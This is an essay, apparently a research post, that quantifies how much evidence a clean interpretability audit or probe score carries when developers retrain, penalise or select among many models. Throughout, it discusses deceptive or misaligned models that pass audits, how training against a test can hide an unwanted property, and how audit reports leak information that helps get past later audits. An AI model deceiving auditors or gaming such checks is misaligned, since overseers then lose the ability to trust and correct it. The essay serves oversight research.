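# How much selection an interpretability audit can bear: optimization pressure and signal, both counted in bits

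## Bits of selection and bits of audit signal

An interpretability audit inspects a neural network's internals for an unwanted property, such as a hidden goal or a habit of deceiving users. Ordinary testing looks only at what the model writes. Suppose a developer trains a language model, audits it, finds signs of deception, and trains again with a different random seed. The developer repeats this until the ninth model gets a clean result, meaning the audit found no sign of the unwanted property, and then releases that model. Because the developer chose the model partly for passing, we need to ask how much evidence the clean result provides. The model may have passed because it lacks the property, or it may have the property in a form the audit misses, which would make the result a false pass.

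Audits of this kind are already part of AI development. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden misaligned objective and had four teams investigate it blind, with interpretability among their techniques. The system card for one of its models has a section on white-box analyses, which covers large-scale monitoring of a model's internal activity during training and a study of the features involved in "transgressive" actions.

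### What an audit reads

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. All the findings of an interpretability audit come from these activations or the weights that produce them.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results into a single score. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and then treat a high score on new text as a sign of deception.

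A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone, so an auditor can list the features active in a model and look for worrying ones.

A circuit is the set of internal components that together compute some behaviour, along with the connections between them. The components may be features or single neurons; *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses neurons. A circuit account describes how the behaviour comes about, whereas a probe score only indicates that something is present. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) combines the two methods by applying circuit tracing to probes.

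### Counting selection

A bit is one halving, so a developer who keeps half of a batch of models has applied one bit of selection, and one who keeps a quarter has applied two. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) generalizes this by ranking all possible outcomes by preference and finding the share that are at least as good as the actual one. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share. If the share is one in a million, the optimization power is about 20 bits.

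A commenter objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials, and it is indeed a poor measure of effort. This matters little for the developer above, because if the training runs are independent, the model that finally passes is a random draw from the models that pass, however many attempts it took.

The share is measured under a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody intervenes. MacDermott and colleagues (2023) put this distribution at the centre of their comparison of measures in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Optimization power is then the logarithm of one over the default probability of doing at least this well. For example, achieving the second best of eight equally likely outcomes gives log2(8/2), or 2 bits. One commenter replied that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem. The problem is milder for audits, since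 the natural default is what the developer's training process produces when nobody consults the audit. But a developer who can afford only three training runs will have a poor estimate of that distribution.

MacDermott and colleagues were not satisfied with any measure they tried. A ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another. When they used utilities instead, adding a disaster with no chance of happening could make the measured optimization arbitrarily low. In a sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) listed six formal requirements and proved that any measure meeting all six is expected utility on some chosen scale. They then described a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that drops one of the six. It measures the smallest change to the default distribution, in KL divergence, that would have achieved a result at least as good.

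The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If Q is the default distribution over models and P is the distribution after selection, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_m P(m)\,\log_2\frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}$$

Selection changes each model's probability by some ratio. The amount of selection is the logarithm of that ratio, averaged over the models that selection now produces. It is zero if selection changed nothing, and infinite if selection yields models that the default process could never have produced.

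If exactly one of eight equally likely models passes, selection raises its probability from 1/8 to 1 and lowers the others' to 0, so the sum has a single term, log2(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits. In general, if a filter passes a fraction p of models, keeping only those multiplies the probability of each by 1/p. Every term in the average is then log2(1/p), so the average, which is the number of selection bits, is also log2(1/p).

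The competing measures of selection agree for a plain filter. If the developer wants only a pass, Yudkowsky's formula gives log2(1/p), where p is the default probability of doing that well. Garrabrant's gives the same number, because no smaller disturbance makes a pass certain. But suppose the developer changes the training itself, and the new training yields models that always pass but that the old process would almost never have produced. Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's figures are still log2(1/p), since Garrabrant's leaves out any disturbance beyond the least that a pass required. The full KL divergence between the old and new distributions of models counts all of the disturbance and can be far larger. It is the useful measure for audits, because the auditor learned how often bad models slip through by studying models of the old kind.

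### Evidence is a different quantity

Comparing selection bits directly with "the information in the audit" is ambiguous, because that phrase can refer to several quantities, all measured in bits.

Of these, evidence matters most for trust. Turing's *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime manuscript that editors typeset and released in 2015, states the rule plainly. Seeing some data multiplies the odds of a theory by a factor, which is the probability of the data if the theory is true divided by the probability of the data if it is false. In Turing's invented figures, two in three men who die of heart failure die in their beds, against one in four of other men, so learning that a man died in bed multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3. Turing used logarithms of these factors so that separate pieces of evidence could be added, provided they are independent both when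 the theory is true and when it is false. His unit was the deciban, a tenth of the logarithm of a factor of ten. In base 2, one unit is a doubling of the odds.

The evidence in a clean audit result is log2 of how many times more likely that result is from a good model than from a bad one. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, called the logarithm of such a ratio "weight of evidence", a name that goes back to the philosopher Charles Peirce. He distinguished it from "amount of information" but noted that both use the same units, which is probably where much of the confusion between them starts.

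Selection bits do not involve that comparison. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same point about optimization in general. An outcome that would arise by chance only once in 1,024 times scores 10 bits, but if any optimizer in the vicinity would have reached at least 100 bits, the outcome is evidence against there being one. To tell which hypothesis a result supports, we need to know how rare it is under both.

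### One test, four counts

This example uses made-up numbers to show how much the quantities can differ. Suppose 10% of the models a training process produces are good. The audit returns only "pass" or "fail", and 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones pass. Out of 100 models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so the overall pass rate is 18%.

| Count | What it measures | In this example |
|---|---|---|
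| Selection bits | How far keeping only passing models moves the distribution of models | log2(1/0.18) = 2.47 |
| Report size | log2 of the number of different reports the audit could have returned | log2(2) = 1 |
| Evidence | log2 of how much likelier a clean result is from a good model than from a bad one | log2(0.9/0.1) = log2(9) = 3.17 |
| Leak | Bits that the reports reveal to whoever, or whatever, adjusts the model next | At most 1 per audit, 0.68 on average |

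A one-bit report can carry more than three bits of evidence because its size depends only on how many answers were possible, while the evidence depends on how unlikely this answer would have been from a bad model. Here, 3.17 bits of evidence raise the odds that a model is good from 1:9 to 1:1, so half of the 18 models that pass are good.

Also, only 0.74 of the 2.47 bits of selection come from raising the share of good models from 10% to 50%. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the other 1.74 bits come from selecting the models that pass among the good ones and among the bad ones. The bad models account for 1.66 of those bits because they rarely pass, so about two thirds of the selection went into finding bad models that pass. Even so, a passing model is five times as likely to be good as an unaudited one.

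### Why a longer report does not hold more of the answer

Mutual information is the average number of bits we learn about one quantity from knowing another. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the standard definition, which is the uncertainty about the first quantity minus the uncertainty that remains once the second is known. Uncertainty means Shannon entropy, the average of log2(1/probability) over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a biased one has less.

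In the example, the auditor starts out 90% sure that the model is bad, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is good. A fail reduces the uncertainty to 0.10 bits. A pass raises it to a full bit, because the auditor now thinks the model is equally likely to be good or bad. Fails make up 82% of results and passes 18%, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.26 bits and the mutual information is 0.21 bits. This is small for a fairly good test, but it is consistent with the 3.17 bits of evidence in each pass, because mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty over both results, while the evidence measures how far a single result shifts the odds.

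A yes/no question has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so a report of any length can share at most 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. At a 10% base rate, the maximum is 0.47 bits. A feature inventory can be far larger. If a sparse autoencoder has a million features and the auditor receives a list of exactly 100 active ones, there are about 2^1,468 possible lists, so the report size is about 1,468 bits. At most 1 bit of that can be about whether the model is good. The rest describes other things about the model, which may be worth knowing for other purposes.

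A longer report can therefore strengthen a clean result substantially only by making false passes rarer. Raising the pass rate of good models from 90% to 100% adds only 0.15 bits of evidence. Cutting the false-pass rate from one in ten to one in a thousand raises the evidence from 3.17 bits to 9.81, and the odds that a passing model is good from even to 100 to 1. The same change raises the mutual information only from 0.21 to 0.38 bits, which is below its ceiling. Evidence has no such ceiling, and it grows as long as someone can find ways to catch the bad models that still pass. More detail in the report is useful to the extent that it helps catch them.

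Good records a property Turing noticed that allows a rough comparison between evidence and searching. When a hypothesis is true, the average factor against it is exactly 1. In the example, a tenth of bad models receive a factor of 9 in favour of being good and the rest receive a factor of 1/9, which averages to 1. A bad model can therefore show e bits of evidence that it is good at most once in every 2 to the power e cases, on average. For ten bits, that is no more than one misleading result per 1,024 bad models. This guarantee is strong for someone who audits a single model but weaker for someone who can search through thousands of variants, and it holds only if the pass rates in the calculation still describe the models under audit.

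### What the reports give away

Those rates can become outdated because the developer learns from the audit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied the same problem in statistics in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). An analyst tests a series of hypotheses against a holdout set, which is data reserved for checking results, and chooses each hypothesis based on the earlier answers. After enough rounds, the hypotheses fit the quirks of the holdout set. The paper's remedy is to give the analyst only a confirmation, which is a single bit, while a hypothesis holds up.

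They also showed how the damage grows with the amount of information the analyst has seen. If everything the analyst has seen so far fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and so at most 2^k versions of the next step. If each version, fixed in advance, would go wrong with a small probability of at most p, the step the analyst actually takes goes wrong with probability at most 2^k × p.

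The argument also applies to an audit that relies on something random and hidden, such as a secret set of test prompts reused each time. Assume that any bad model chosen beforehand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing, and that good models keep passing 90% of the time. After five pass/fail reports, a bad model that the developer has adjusted in response has at most a 32-in-a-thousand chance of passing, and the guaranteed evidence from a clean result has dropped from 9.81 bits to 4.81. Each leaked bit can remove one bit of evidence. After ten reports, the upper bound on the chance of a false pass exceeds 1, so a clean result carries no guaranteed evidence. This is a worst case, and it does not apply to a developer who ignores the reports and retrains from scratch.

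How to measure the leak is less settled than the factor of two suggests. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the average bias in a reported result with the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the noise in the data. But an average can mislead when the concern is a rare but complete disclosure. Smith compares two programs that handle a secret number, here taken to be 64 bits long. One prints the whole secret whenever it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints "1", which leaks about 8.2 bits on average. The other always prints the last 9 bits. The second program leaks more on average, but it leaves 55 bits to guess, while the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight. An audit that usually returns "no concerns" but occasionally returns the exact feature and prompt that exposed a model resembles the first program. Dwork and colleagues'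 measure, max-information, accounts for such rare disclosures by taking the largest factor by which any output could change the probability of any dataset.

A report of r bits can leak at most r bits, so a pass/fail verdict keeps the leak small. A list of features or a circuit account gives the auditor more chances to catch a bad model, but it also tells the developer much more about how to get past the next audit. Whether the larger report is worth using depends on what the developer does with it. The developer may discard failing models, rank many of them by score, repair a model after each report, or train directly on the audit's output. Selection, report size, evidence and leak grow at different rates in each case, so the analysis of each must establish which reaches its limit first and whether a clean result then still favours a good model.

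## Retraining until a pass/fail test comes back clean

In the earlier example, 10% of models are good and the test is right 90% of the time. Suppose that the developer trains each model on an idea drawn at random from a long list. The developer could keep the test out of training, apply it to each finished model and discard any that fail. Alternatively, the developer could add a penalty for failure to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. Both methods put pressure on models to pass. Alignment researchers have argued about whether the difference between them matters, and in this example it matters a great deal.

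### Discarding failures or penalising them

As before, half of the models that pass are good. A developer who discards failures and draws another idea at random is equally likely to end up with any of the passing models, so the final model has a 50% chance of being good. With an 18% pass rate, getting a model that passes takes about 5.6 training runs on average.

The 50% follows from the setup by Bayes' rule. The setup doesn't determine the corresponding probability for the penalty, because that depends on the path gradient descent takes. But suppose the test is easy to get around, so that every bad model that fails has almost the same weights as a bad model that passes, and likewise for good models. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is then a small change to the weights that changes the test result but leaves the unwanted property in place. Every model now passes, so a pass is no evidence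 that a model is good, and the chance that it is good is probably about 10%, the base rate.

The table shows what happens to the four groups of models under both procedures, assuming that the penalty moves every failing model to its passing neighbour and never turns a bad model into a good one.

| | Default training | Discard until one passes | Penalise failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, passes | 9% | 50% | 10% |
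| Good, fails | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Bad, passes | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| Bad, fails | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Selection bits | 0 | 2.47 | 3.00 |
| Evidence in a pass, in bits | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0 |

The penalty applies only about half a bit more selection than discarding does, but it removes all 3.17 bits of evidence. Discarding multiplies the shares of good and bad passing models by the same factor, 5.6, so the ratio between them stays at one to one. The penalty multiplies the share of bad passing models by 10 and the share of good ones by only 1.1, because nearly all the models it converts are bad. The number of selection bits alone doesn't show this difference. The figure of 3.00 bits is a minimum because it measures only changes in the shares of the four groups. If default training rarely produces the neighbours, the full KL divergence between the old and new distributions of models is larger.

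How well discarding failed models works depends on the base rate and the test. If 1% of ideas work and good models are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a pass moves the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, and the chance that the model is good is about 2%. Several weak tests could make up for this if they err independently. Seven such tests would multiply the odds by 128 and bring the chance to 56%. But if each test passes 90% of good models and 45% of bad ones, fewer than one model in a hundred would pass all seven, and the developer would train about 118 models for each one kept. Independence is also a strong assumption for tests that all use the same activations.

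### The ceiling on selection

Discarding more models does not mean more selection here. If the draws are independent and the assumed rates are right, a model that passes after a developer has discarded 50 others is as trustworthy as one that passes on the first draw.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) analysed a language model that drafts n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Many researchers had put the KL divergence of this procedure at log(n) − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms, which grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The best of n drafts is the better answer with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the divergence approaches but never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula gives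 8.56 bits at n = 1,024.

The same calculation applies to a developer who trains n models and keeps one that passes, or keeps any one of them if none pass. The exact figures for an 18% pass rate compare with the formula as follows.

| Models trained | Chance that at least one passes | Exact selection bits | Bits by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.60 | 2.02 |
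| 20 | 98% | 2.30 | 2.95 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2.47 | 5.22 |

Once the developer has trained enough models that at least one is nearly certain to pass, training more gives them nothing more to select on, because the test cannot rank passing models. Selection is limited to 2.47 bits, the same as for a plain filter, and only a stricter test can raise that limit.

A developer who keeps drawing models until one passes reaches the ceiling exactly. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure "rewind-and-repeat" and estimate its selection from the number of trials alone. If the first pass comes on trial M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), again in natural units. A pass on the first trial gives an estimate of 0, and a pass on the ninth gives 2.72, or 3.92 bits. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true value. They rise with M because needing many trials suggests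 a low pass rate, even though the extra trials do not themselves add selection. The number of discarded models is therefore useful for estimating selection when nobody knows the rates in advance.

### When nobody knows how many ideas work

So far we have assumed the developer knows that 10% of the ideas work. In practice, the developer is more likely to be unsure what share of them work, because alignment may be easy enough that many succeed or hard enough that none do. Suppose it is equally likely that none of the ideas work and that 20% do. The average is still 10%.

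If no idea works, every model is bad and 10% of them pass. If 20% of ideas work, the pass rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, of which 18 points come from good models. Averaged over the two cases, the first candidate's chance of passing is (10% + 26%) / 2 = 18%, and its chance of both being good and passing is (0% + 18%) / 2 = 9%. A first candidate that passes therefore has a 9/18 = 50% chance of being good, as before.

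Now suppose ten candidates fail. The probability of ten failures in a row is 0.9^10, or 0.349, if no idea works, and 0.74^10, or 0.049, if 20% do. The chance that the list contains any working ideas falls from 50% to 0.049/(0.349 + 0.049), or 12.4%. Before anyone tests the eleventh model, the chance that it is good is a fifth of that, about 2.5%. A pass multiplies the odds that it is good by 9, from roughly 1:39 to 1:4.4, which is a chance of about 19%.

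The pass still provides 3.17 bits of evidence, but the ten failures before it had already taken away 2.1 bits by making a bad list more likely. A pass after five failures would mean a 34% chance that the model is good, and a pass after twenty would mean only about a 3% chance.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can be much more closely related than ideas on a list. In the extreme case, the training method alone determines whether the model is good, and the test errs independently on each seed. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the model is good by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. If the first run passes, the model has a 50% chance of being good. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel and the chance is 10%. If eight runs fail and the ninth passes, the odds are about one in 43 million. Real cases will fall between this extreme and one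 in which each run's quality is independent, but retraining with a new seed in the hope of a better result is closer to the extreme where the method decides everything.

The number of discarded models is therefore evidence about whether the released model is good, and developers should report it. In the example with two possible lists, suppose the developer always keeps trying candidates until one passes. If 20% of ideas work, the released model is good with probability 18/26, or 69%. If none work, it is certainly bad. An outsider who knows only that the released model passed should put the chance that it is good at 35%. That chance rises to 50% if the outsider learns that it was the first candidate, or falls to 19% if they learn that ten others failed first.

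Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on an alignment assessment of the current ones. Like experience with earlier models, a record of failed candidates is evidence about the base rate, because it shows how often the training process goes wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A count of discarded models would not settle that question, but it would let outsiders correct for one way a pass can mislead.

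### Developers do not draw at random

Developers usually choose their next experiment based on which models did well, rather than at random. They also usually want the best result they can get, whereas the calculation above assumed they would stop at the first pass. Machine learning developers already do this routinely when they compare models on a holdout set. They can overfit to it, but in practice the problem is much smaller than overfitting to training data. The process still involves a lot of trying things and keeping what works, so it is closer to random redrawing than gradient descent is, though it is not the same.

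A developer can also learn from failures by dropping a family of ideas that keeps failing, which raises the base rate for the next draw. With enough runs to spare, this beats blind redrawing. The risk is that the developer also learns what the test responds to, and this risk grows when the test returns more than a pass or a fail. Anthropic gave such a search to AI agents, which looked for training methods that improved scores on safety benchmarks for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The researchers then checked the best method with Petri, a separate behavioural audit that runs over many turns of conversation, and found that the resulting model was still safer than the baseline. That result is more convincing than another good score on the benchmarks that guided the search.

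A deeper objection is that every training process puts some pressure on models to pass. For example, when human raters reward answers that seem honest, the loss already contains a rough proxy for alignment. "Default training" is then one mixture of proxies among many, and there is no special reason to think it is the best one. To compare training methods, we need to work out the odds that a passing model is good separately for each method, because a change in training can alter the base rate as well as how often good and bad models pass.

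A penalty may make the test uninformative and still produce a better model than retraining would, if it raises the base rate of good models enough. In the main example, a penalty that makes every model pass removes 3.17 bits of evidence, so it produces a better model only if it raises the base rate from 10% to more than 50%. It also avoids the discarded runs. With the weak test from earlier, the penalty would remove only 1 bit, so raising the base rate from 1% to above about 2% would be enough.

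A penalty applied early in training could plausibly produce more good models, even if any capable bad model could fool the finished test. Early on, a model may be too weak to fake the behaviour that the test rewards, so it can pass only by acquiring the real disposition, which it may then keep as it grows more capable. This could happen even if a nearby bad model would pass, because the rest of the loss also affects where training goes. If the other terms strongly favour the failing version of a bad model, a small penalty will hardly move the model towards the passing version.

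Retraining can also have the opposite effect and favor bad models. Suppose a test rewards a model for admitting few mistakes. A mostly good model with small faults will admit them and lose marks, while a dishonest one can deny everything. Training on that test could lower the base rate of good models, and bad models might end up passing more often than good ones, in which case a pass would be evidence against the model. Experiments that train models directly against a probe give some idea of which outcome to expect.

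So the 10% figure for the penalty depends on the assumption that the penalty only hides the problem. The 50% figure for discarding is more reliable, but it applies only if the developer can afford to keep discarding models. With three training runs, the chance that at least one passes is only 45%. If none does, the developer has to release a model that failed, release nothing or find money for more runs. For a developer with so few runs, the chance that the first model is good may matter more than the quality of the test.

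### Keeping a test back

A developer with several tests can train on some and save the others for the end. This helps only if a bad model that has learned to pass the training tests still tends to fail the ones held back. Two tests that rely on the same sign of deception will probably both miss such a model, and this is difficult to check in advance.

Deadlines make it hard to keep evaluation separate from training. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist criticised the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, saying that the company ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, used the results to guide the training and apparently stopped when enough results were good. The released model could then be a "lucky roll", the first snapshot to pass by chance. Snapshots from one training run are also similar to each other, so earlier failures should count heavily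 against a later pass.

A system card co-author told nostalgebraist that the actual rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining issue was serious enough to delay the launch. If the team had used one evaluation heavily in training, it gave more weight to others. The co-author acknowledged that the separation was not completely strict, since the team had not deliberately ignored any evaluation until the end. The early snapshots also gave some reassurance, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during development. This argument is reasonable, and stronger if readers can see how often the early snapshots failed and on what.

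Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* treats a similar loop as a deliberate strategy. Developers audit a model during fine-tuning, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training, change it and try again. The essay warns that each round applies a little selection pressure against the audits. It considers thousands of rounds plausible with many excellent and varied tests, but says a handful of rounds could be too many with only two or three. The pressure arises because each new attempt uses what the last audit revealed, so redrawing models at random would not weaken the tests in this way. The essay recommends changing plans if models keep failing in consistent ways, which fits the ten-failures calculation. It also recommends adding new tests late in the process if many rounds are needed. A late test can still catch a model that earlier rounds tuned to the old tests, but the earlier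 failures remain evidence about the base rate.

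## Choosing the best of many models by one probe score

In the earlier example, selection stopped at 2.47 bits because a pass/fail test cannot rank the models that pass, whereas a probe score can. Suppose a developer trains m models, runs each on a set of test prompts, averages the probe's readings for each model and releases the one with the least suspicious average. Each additional model gives another chance of an unusually clean score, whether or not any of the models is good.

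Companies already choose models this way with ordinary benchmarks. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots. Trials on the real site showed that a provider can raise its best score even by entering identical models.

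### How far the winning score can mislead

Let a higher score mean a cleaner model. Model i's score, s_i, is the average it would get over many repeats, μ_i, plus noise. The noise averages zero for any model picked in advance, but it averages above zero for the highest-scoring model, because positive noise makes a model more likely to score highest. Russo and Zou bound this average overstatement, assuming the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

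The proof starts from a general inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any quantity f, the average of f under P is at most D(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Here D is the KL divergence in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Let Q be the usual distribution of the noise in model i's score, P its distribution when model i wins, and f the noise times a constant λ. If Δ_i is the average noise when model i wins, and D_i is the divergence between P and Q, the assumption about tails gives

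$$\lambda\Delta_i \le D_i + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Setting λ to Δ_i/σ² makes this as tight as possible and leaves Δ_i² ≤ 2σ²D_i. Now average over the possible winners. The average of D_i is at most I, the mutual information between the choice and the full set of scores, because one score cannot reveal more about the choice than all of them together. The square of an average is also at most the average of the squares. With T as the winner, this gives

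$$\mathbb{E}[s_T-\mu_T]\le\sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

The information I cannot exceed the entropy of the choice, which is at most ln m. It reaches ln m when the developer picks the model with the top score and all the models are equally likely to have that score.

### Ninety bad models

Suppose good models score 3σ higher than bad ones on average, and every candidate is bad. Under the bound, the winner can score as high as an average good model once √(2 ln m) reaches 3, so ln m is 4.5 and m is about 90, or 6.5 bits of searching.

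The bound is pessimistic for normal noise. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the exact average for the best of up to 200 draws, which is 2.47σ for 90 draws and 2.75σ for 200. Ma and Tian (2025) give the correction that √(2 ln m) leaves out. This correction shrinks so slowly that it still matters at any realistic number of models. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an average of 3σ for about 445 models, or 8.8 bits.

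With normal noise, a score equal to the good models' average is e^4.5, or about 90, times more likely to come from a good model than from a bad one. That is 6.5 bits of evidence, the same as the pessimistic figure. The match holds for any gap. If good and bad models differ by d standard deviations, an average good score carries d²/2 nats of evidence, and the bound allows the best of e^(d²/2) bad models to equal that score. A single score can therefore withstand roughly as many bits of selection as it carries bits of evidence, and somewhat more if the noise is normal.

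| Gap between good and bad | AUROC | Evidence in an average good score, in bits | Bad models to search, by the bound | Bad models to search, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 92.1% | 2.9 | 7 | about 27 |
| 3σ | 98.3% | 6.5 | 90 | about 445 |
| 4σ | 99.8% | 11.5 | about 3,000 | about 18,000 |

AUROC is the chance that a random good case scores cleaner than a random bad one. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) reports AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% for its best probes in two simulated settings, where the probes had to spot the steps at which an AI agent pursued a hidden side task. Those figures describe steps within a run, and a probe might separate whole models better or worse. If it did equally well, the gap between the scores of good and bad models would be close to 3σ.

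A score of 3σ can be strong evidence for a model or strong evidence against it, depending on how many candidates the model was chosen from. An auditor who believes that the developer trained only one model should multiply the odds that it is good by 90. If the auditor knows that it was the best of 90, the score has to be compared under the two lists of ideas from the previous section, one with no working ideas and one in which 20% work. The second list would supply about 18 good models, and the best of them would almost always score well above 3σ. A winning score of exactly 3σ is therefore about 620 times more likely if none of the ideas work than if 20% do.

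### Counting the selection

The mutual information in the bound measures how far noise decided the choice, so it is not a count of selection bits. For the best of n independent candidates, the formula for selection from the previous section comes from the winner's percentile u. By default every percentile is equally likely, so the density is 1. The winner's density is n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 candidates must all fall below it. The KL divergence between the two is

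$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 1,000 this comes to 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits, and for n = 90, 5.1 bits. Keeping only the top thousandth of models would take 9.97 bits of selection. Choosing the best of 1,000 takes less because the winner sometimes falls outside the top thousandth. Doubling the number of candidates adds about one bit.

As the coin example showed, the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is nearly exact if no two outcomes share a score and each outcome is rare. It is then too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the highest default probability of any outcome. With 1,000 candidates, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 nats requires δ below about five in a billion. Trained networks should easily meet this requirement, since two runs practically never end with identical weights. Rounding the probe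 score to a few grades would create ties and bring back a ceiling. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), later work obtained similar upper bounds without requiring every outcome to have its own score.

The formula also assumes that the score is a fixed property of the model. If 1,000 models are identical and their scores differ only because of the prompts chosen, picking the highest scorer uses 9.97 bits of information about the noise but applies no selection to the models. The winner's score is inflated, but the winner is no worse than the others.

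### When some candidates really are better

The overstatement shrinks if the candidates differ in quality, because the choice then depends less on noise and is more predictable. If two candidates are equally good and the noise is normal, the choice has 1 bit of entropy and the winning score overstates by 0.56σ on average. If one candidate is 3σ better, it wins 98% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.12 bits, and the overstatement falls to 0.06σ. Russo and Zou found the same pattern when they simulated 1,000 candidates and varied one candidate's advantage from 1σ to 4σ.

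Ranking can therefore work very well. With a 3σ gap, a single good model among 90 gets the top score 69% of the time, while a random pick would select it about 1% of the time. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being good, the top scorer of 90 is good 99% of the time. The danger is a training method that produces only bad models, because then there is no good candidate to make the choice predictable.

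Candidates from one method also tend to share errors, which reduces the effective number of tries. If half of the noise variance is common to all 90 models, the winner's score exceeds its true value by 1.75σ on average instead of 2.47σ. In Yang and Chen's calculations, 27 related variants require the same margin of victory as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores correlate.

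The correlation between models has to be measured on the score used to rank them, and it can differ greatly from how similarly the models behave. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 across all test questions but only 0.46 in the combined score, because a small mathematics benchmark accounted for 91% of that score's variance. Models that behave almost identically might likewise have quite different probe scores. Yang and Chen's method also requires the developer to fix the set of candidates in advance, so it does not cover new models designed in response to earlier scores.

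A developer can make the choice less sensitive to noise by adding randomness. Picking at random among the top ten of 90 models lowers Russo and Zou's bound from 3.0σ to 2.1σ. Aminian and colleagues study a smoother rule for choosing language-model answers, in which the chance of picking an answer rises exponentially with its score. They found that this reduced the harm from optimising a flawed score, especially when the score was poor. In Russo and Zou's simulations, a similar rule greatly reduced bias but found fewer of the truly better candidates when their advantage was moderate.

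### Errors with heavy tails

All these figures assume that large errors are very rare. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2016) derives bounds for noise with heavier tails. If we know only that the noise has standard deviation σ, the overstatement can be as large as σ√(m − 1), which is 3σ for ten models.

A simple case reaches that limit. Suppose that one of ten models, chosen at random, scores 3σ above its true level and the other nine score σ/3 below theirs. Each model's noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, but if the models are equally bad, picking the top score always selects the one whose score is 3σ too high.

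Knowing more about the tails helps, but the limit can still grow quickly. If the average fourth power of the noise is finite, the limit grows like the fourth root of m, and Jiao and colleagues give independent heavy-tailed errors that come close to this kind of growth. Going from 90 candidates to 9,000 raises the limit from 3.0σ to 4.3σ for light tails, but more than triples a limit that grows like the fourth root. If the models are equally likely to win, the mutual information between choice and scores is ln m in both cases, so it doesn't show which growth rate applies.

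Stronger selection can even stop improving the chosen model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a score equal to true quality plus an independent error, and keep only outcomes that score above a threshold. If the error has much heavier tails than the quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the selected outcomes back down to the average for all outcomes, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality keeps rising.

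The two reward models they tested, which score language-model answers, appeared to be light-tailed. This result is mildly reassuring about learned scores, although real quality can still fall when a developer optimises hard against a reward model. The result does not establish how a probe's errors vary across separately trained models. A developer with 90 models also has almost no data on errors rarer than one in 90.

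### Noise and blind spots

If the noise comes from the choice of test prompts, the developer can choose the winner on one set of prompts and report its score on another. The choice then contains no information about the new noise, so I and the bias are both zero. Using four times as many independent prompts also halves σ.

But the best of 90 bad models can look just as good if the scores vary because of lasting differences in how the models represent deception. Testing it on fresh prompts will then give much the same clean score. Averaging over fresh training runs would even out those differences, but the developer is releasing this particular model.

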